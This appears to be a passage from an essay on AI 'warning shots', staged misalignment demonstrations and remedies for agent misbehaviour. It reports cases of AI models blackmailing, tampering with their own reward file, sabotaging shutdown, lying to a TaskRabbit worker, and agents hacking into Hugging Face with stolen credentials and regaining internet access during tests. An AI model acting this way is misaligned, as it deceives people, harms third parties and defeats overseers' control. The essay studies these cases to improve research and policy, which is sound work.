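Even companies that take a warning seriously may not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to explain why. In a simplified version, every company would lose 100 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it, and the probability of one is 10% whichever company wins the race. Each company therefore expects to lose 10 whether it wins or not. If a warning shot convinces the companies that they would lose 1,000 instead, the expected loss rises to 100, but it is still the same for winners and losers, so winning is as attractive as before.

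Now suppose each company puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it wins and 20% if its rival does. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, winning cuts a company's expected loss by 10. If it means a loss of 1,000, winning cuts the expected loss by 100, so the warning gives both companies a stronger reason to race. On this model, a warning shot helps only if it changes what the companies stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make them liable for damage. But OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models after the intrusion, so an event can slow a company at least briefly.

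### The case for demonstrations

A demonstration can reveal a failure before it hurts anyone. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the UK AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that until recently people often dismissed misalignment as science fiction. A test in which a model misbehaves is harder to dismiss than an argument that it might.

*Model organisms of misalignment*, a research proposal from Anthropic, acknowledged that there was almost no strong evidence for the most worrying kinds of misalignment. It suggested building models that showed each component of an AI takeover, such as deceptive reasoning, then combining the components into a complete demonstration. Researchers could use the result to test safety methods or to "ring a fire alarm".

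The proposal would measure how artificial the conditions have to be before a model deceives researchers. If they have to push the model very hard, the danger is probably further away than if it deceives them in a realistic setting. The results could also be reassuring. If ordinary safety training reliably removed deception from models that researchers had built to deceive, that would be evidence that deception is unlikely to survive training in practice.

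Some demonstrations are more openly meant to persuade. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Aengus Lynch, who led the blackmail study, says he wanted to educate people with a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible".

*Warning shots*, a forum post, argues that people don't need a catastrophe to take AI risk seriously. According to the post, most people are not paying attention or don't understand the situation, but less harmful events and public statements can fix both problems. It points out that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. This comparison makes the case for AI look stronger than it is, because physicists could calculate roughly how much energy a bomb would release, whereas specialists still disagree about how much harm misaligned AI will do.

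A commenter on the post doubted that logic would move many people, and thought a warning had to be visceral but not necessarily real. The commenter recommended written scenarios, films and perhaps a video game. Nobody has to retract an openly fictional story, which is an advantage over the story about a drone killing its operator. But unlike a good demonstration, fiction provides no evidence that the failure can happen.

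### The case against

In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, made threats against users. Many people found this funny because Sydney had no way of carrying them out. Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, uses the episode to argue that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so people can disagree about whether the same event is a warning or an easily patched bug. People who promise to worry once they see a warning shot therefore haven't said what evidence would convince them.

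Gwern expects early warnings to look incompetent or even adorable, like a small child threatening to kill somebody. Adults laugh at the child because children almost always grow up to be safe, but they have no such assurance about AI. Each harmless failure can make people more complacent. Gwern compares this to industrial accidents, where investigators often find a series of near misses that staff had learned to ignore.

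The reactions to the Hugging Face intrusion support Gwern's main claim. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, wrote that if this didn't convince people that misalignment would be a key concern, nothing obvious would. But the people Kahn and Forlini interviewed drew different conclusions. Clem Delangue, whose company hosts open AI models, thought the attack showed the need for open models without restrictions. Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity company Trua, thought it showed the need for better online credentials. Jake Williams, a security researcher, suspected a failure of control in OpenAI's laboratory and asked why any business would trust OpenAI with its data.

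These views are compatible, and all may be partly right. The agents did use stolen credentials, for instance. But two of the three people recommended something close to what their own companies offer, which suggests they had their remedies ready before the event.

Some campaigners argue more broadly that people learn from an event only if they already have an explanation ready. If agents like Paul's robbed three banks on the same night, one bank might blame a gang, another a faulty software update, and the third a dishonest employee. Most people would have stopped following the story by the time investigators found the common cause. Hugging Face's first report similarly described the intrusion as a kind of attack the industry had been expecting.

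The argument is too strong if it means that the explanation must always come before the event. Reporters changed their account within a day of OpenAI's admission, and probably few of them were experts on reward hacking. An explanation given at the time of the event can work if people trust its source. The campaigners could reply that the next company may not admit what happened.

A policy that is ready when a disaster strikes may not address the disaster's cause. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. It also cites COVID-19, which made many people consider whether a laboratory leak could cause such a disaster but did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

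Staged demonstrations may also convince mainly people who were already worried. *Demo papers* (2025) defines a demo paper as an experimental proof that some bad behaviour is possible, which reveals little about how likely it is. Its main example is a 2024 study in which a model tampered with its own reward, essentially by editing a file called "compute_reward.py". The model did so only after special training on a series of increasingly bad behaviours, and even then very rarely. People who already expect AI to seek control will take this as early evidence of it, but sceptics will consider the exercise artificial.

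### What gets officials' attention

Some people who follow AI policy expect national security officials to respond more to weapons and hacking than to signs of misalignment. If a company catches a model copying itself to another server, an official may see a strange fault that the company has already fixed, whereas a model that can break into a power grid fits a threat the official has worked on for years. CSIS similarly finds that policymakers are increasingly aware of misuse but less aware of misalignment.

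Events in 2026 fit this expectation. According to Kahn and Forlini, the Trump administration came into office determined to regulate AI lightly. Its approach began to change in April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed security officials and financial regulators. In June the president ordered the government to strengthen its networks and set up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber capabilities. The same week, the government restricted exports of Mythos and a related model, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. It lifted the restrictions two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

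*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that product launches can be "focusing events", moments when people voice their concerns about a technology. The launch of Mythos seems to have been one, and no disaster prompted the response to it. Anthropic's blackmail study had been mentioned in Congress, according to Transformer, but Kahn and Forlini's account of federal policy includes no action resulting from it.

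Attention to hacking can still leave misalignment unaddressed. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, then released it widely on 9 July after talks about its safeguards. On 8 July, agents in OpenAI's own tests, which ran without the safeguards it uses for customers, had regained access to the internet. Wallich told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation does not cover models a company uses internally.

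The focus on hacking is still reasonable. An agent has to be able to hack before it can rob a bank for Marta or Paul, and a government that knows a model has this ability has good reason to demand better containment. But the government also needs to ask what the model does when nobody has requested an attack.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Suppose AI agents commit 100 thefts from a bank. Criminals order 90 of them, and agents commit the other 10 while working for honest customers. Identity checks on users stop half of the criminals' thefts and none of the others, or 45 in all. A monitor that watches agents' actions stops 40% of each kind, or 40 in all, so identity checks look slightly better.

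If the thefts were evenly split between the two kinds, identity checks would stop only 25, while monitoring would still stop 40. With these invented figures, identity checks stop more thefts than monitoring only if criminals order more than 80% of them. People who have heard only about thefts like Marta's may assume that criminals order nearly all the thefts.

The monitor has to check what the agent does, because one that only reads users' requests would not flag Paul's. CSIS recommends several other measures that apply to what agents do, including limited permissions, human approval for important actions, and activity records. It also calls for research into safer training.

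| Remedy | Marta's theft | Paul's theft |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on users | Help, unless she uses a stolen account | No help |
| Training models to refuse harmful requests | Helps | Little help, because his request was harmless |
| Monitoring agents' actions | Helps | Helps, but the agent may still be inclined to steal |
| Approval for large transfers | Helps if somebody other than Marta must approve | Helps |
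| Records of requests and actions | Help police find her | Help show that he did not order the theft |
| Removing rewards for cheating in training | Little help | Addresses the cause |

Choosing the last remedy requires knowing what went wrong in training. After the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. *If Anyone Builds It* argued in August 2025 that AI companies could not investigate their failures as NASA had, and merely retrained their models until bad behaviour became rare. The companies have since done somewhat better at investigating the blackmail and the Hugging Face intrusion.

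### What a fair demonstration would disclose

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model pretending to be blind as it tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. *The New York Times* later used the story in an article about how AI could destroy humanity. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf. The full instructions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also hinted that the model should lie.

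A fair demonstration would make such details easy to find. If researchers staged Paul's theft, their summary might look like this:

| What to disclose | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Who set the goal | We asked the agent to earn money quickly and did not suggest a crime |
| What the researchers arranged | We built a fake bank with weak security and offered no lawful way to earn money |
| How many scenes they tried | This was the 40th scene, and the first 39 produced no theft |
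| How often it happened | The agent robbed the bank in 30 of 100 runs |
| What happened in a control condition | When we also offered a paid job, it robbed the bank in 2 of 100 runs |
| How they counted a theft | A program checked whether money had left the bank |

The number of scenes matters because a long search can turn up a dramatic result by luck. If researchers run 200 scenes once each, and each has a 1% chance of producing something alarming, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The number of runs also matters when results are reassuring, because an agent that never steals in 20 runs could still have a true theft rate of nearly 14%.

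A control condition helps rule out more ordinary explanations. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a study in which models appeared to sabotage their own shutdown. Later researchers found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues also gave a small model extra training on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular tastes in art. Depending on the material, 4.5% to 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. A study that trains a model on harmful material should therefore compare its result with the rate for a model trained on harmless but unusual material, not with zero.

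The counting method can make an even bigger difference. When Gupta and colleagues had AI models judge one set of answers in several ways, the share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and how they treated borderline scores. They want claims to match the evidence, so that researchers who have shown only what a model did would not claim to know why.

Researchers have other examples to follow. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* recommends realistic scenes with clear instructions and no hidden nudges towards misbehaviour. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, though it initially covers only chemistry and biology. Anthropic's 2026 report on simulated fraud and sabotage moves in this direction by giving rough estimates of how often each behaviour occurs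 and including slightly different versions of some scenes.

The public may not hear how a result was staged, even when the research paper discloses it. Transformer complained that most coverage of the blackmail study failed to emphasise how hard the researchers had tried to produce blackmail. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the study, replied that they had put this "front-and-centre" and were not necessarily to blame for misreadings. Both can be right, but researchers could make the setup harder to leave out by describing it in the same sentence as the result, such as "An agent with no lawful way to earn money robbed a fake bank in 30 of 100 runs."

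Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher, told Transformer that using scary demonstrations to win over policymakers is a valid tactic, but that people should treat them separately from scientific measurements. Under that distinction, a vivid demonstration would be acceptable if nobody presented it as an estimate of how often agents misbehave. Researchers would still need to disclose how they produced it, particularly since false beliefs can outlast a correction.

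### Which proposals have researchers tested?

Researchers have tested the technical remedies more than the claims about persuasion. Anthropic has measured the effects of different kinds of training, and OpenAI has measured the effects of its customer safeguards. Gupta and colleagues have not shown that their proposed checklist improves studies. Nobody seems to have tested whether identity checks would prevent thefts by agents.

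The conditions for a successful warning shot come from reasoning about past and imagined events, and the game theory describes a simplified race. Gwern and the campaigners rely on examples. *Demo papers* offers no data on whether demonstrations persuade sceptics. The frightening articles in Hou and colleagues' experiment gave general warnings and did not report staged tests.

One experiment could test both whether disclosing the staging matters and whether people need an explanation beforehand. Everyone would read about a staged version of Paul's theft, but only half would learn how the researchers had arranged it. Half of each group would first read a short explanation of reward hacking. Everyone would then read about an unexplained theft by a different agent, suggest a cause and choose a remedy. If the campaigners are right, the demonstration should lead people to consider training as a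 possible cause mainly when they have read the explanation first.
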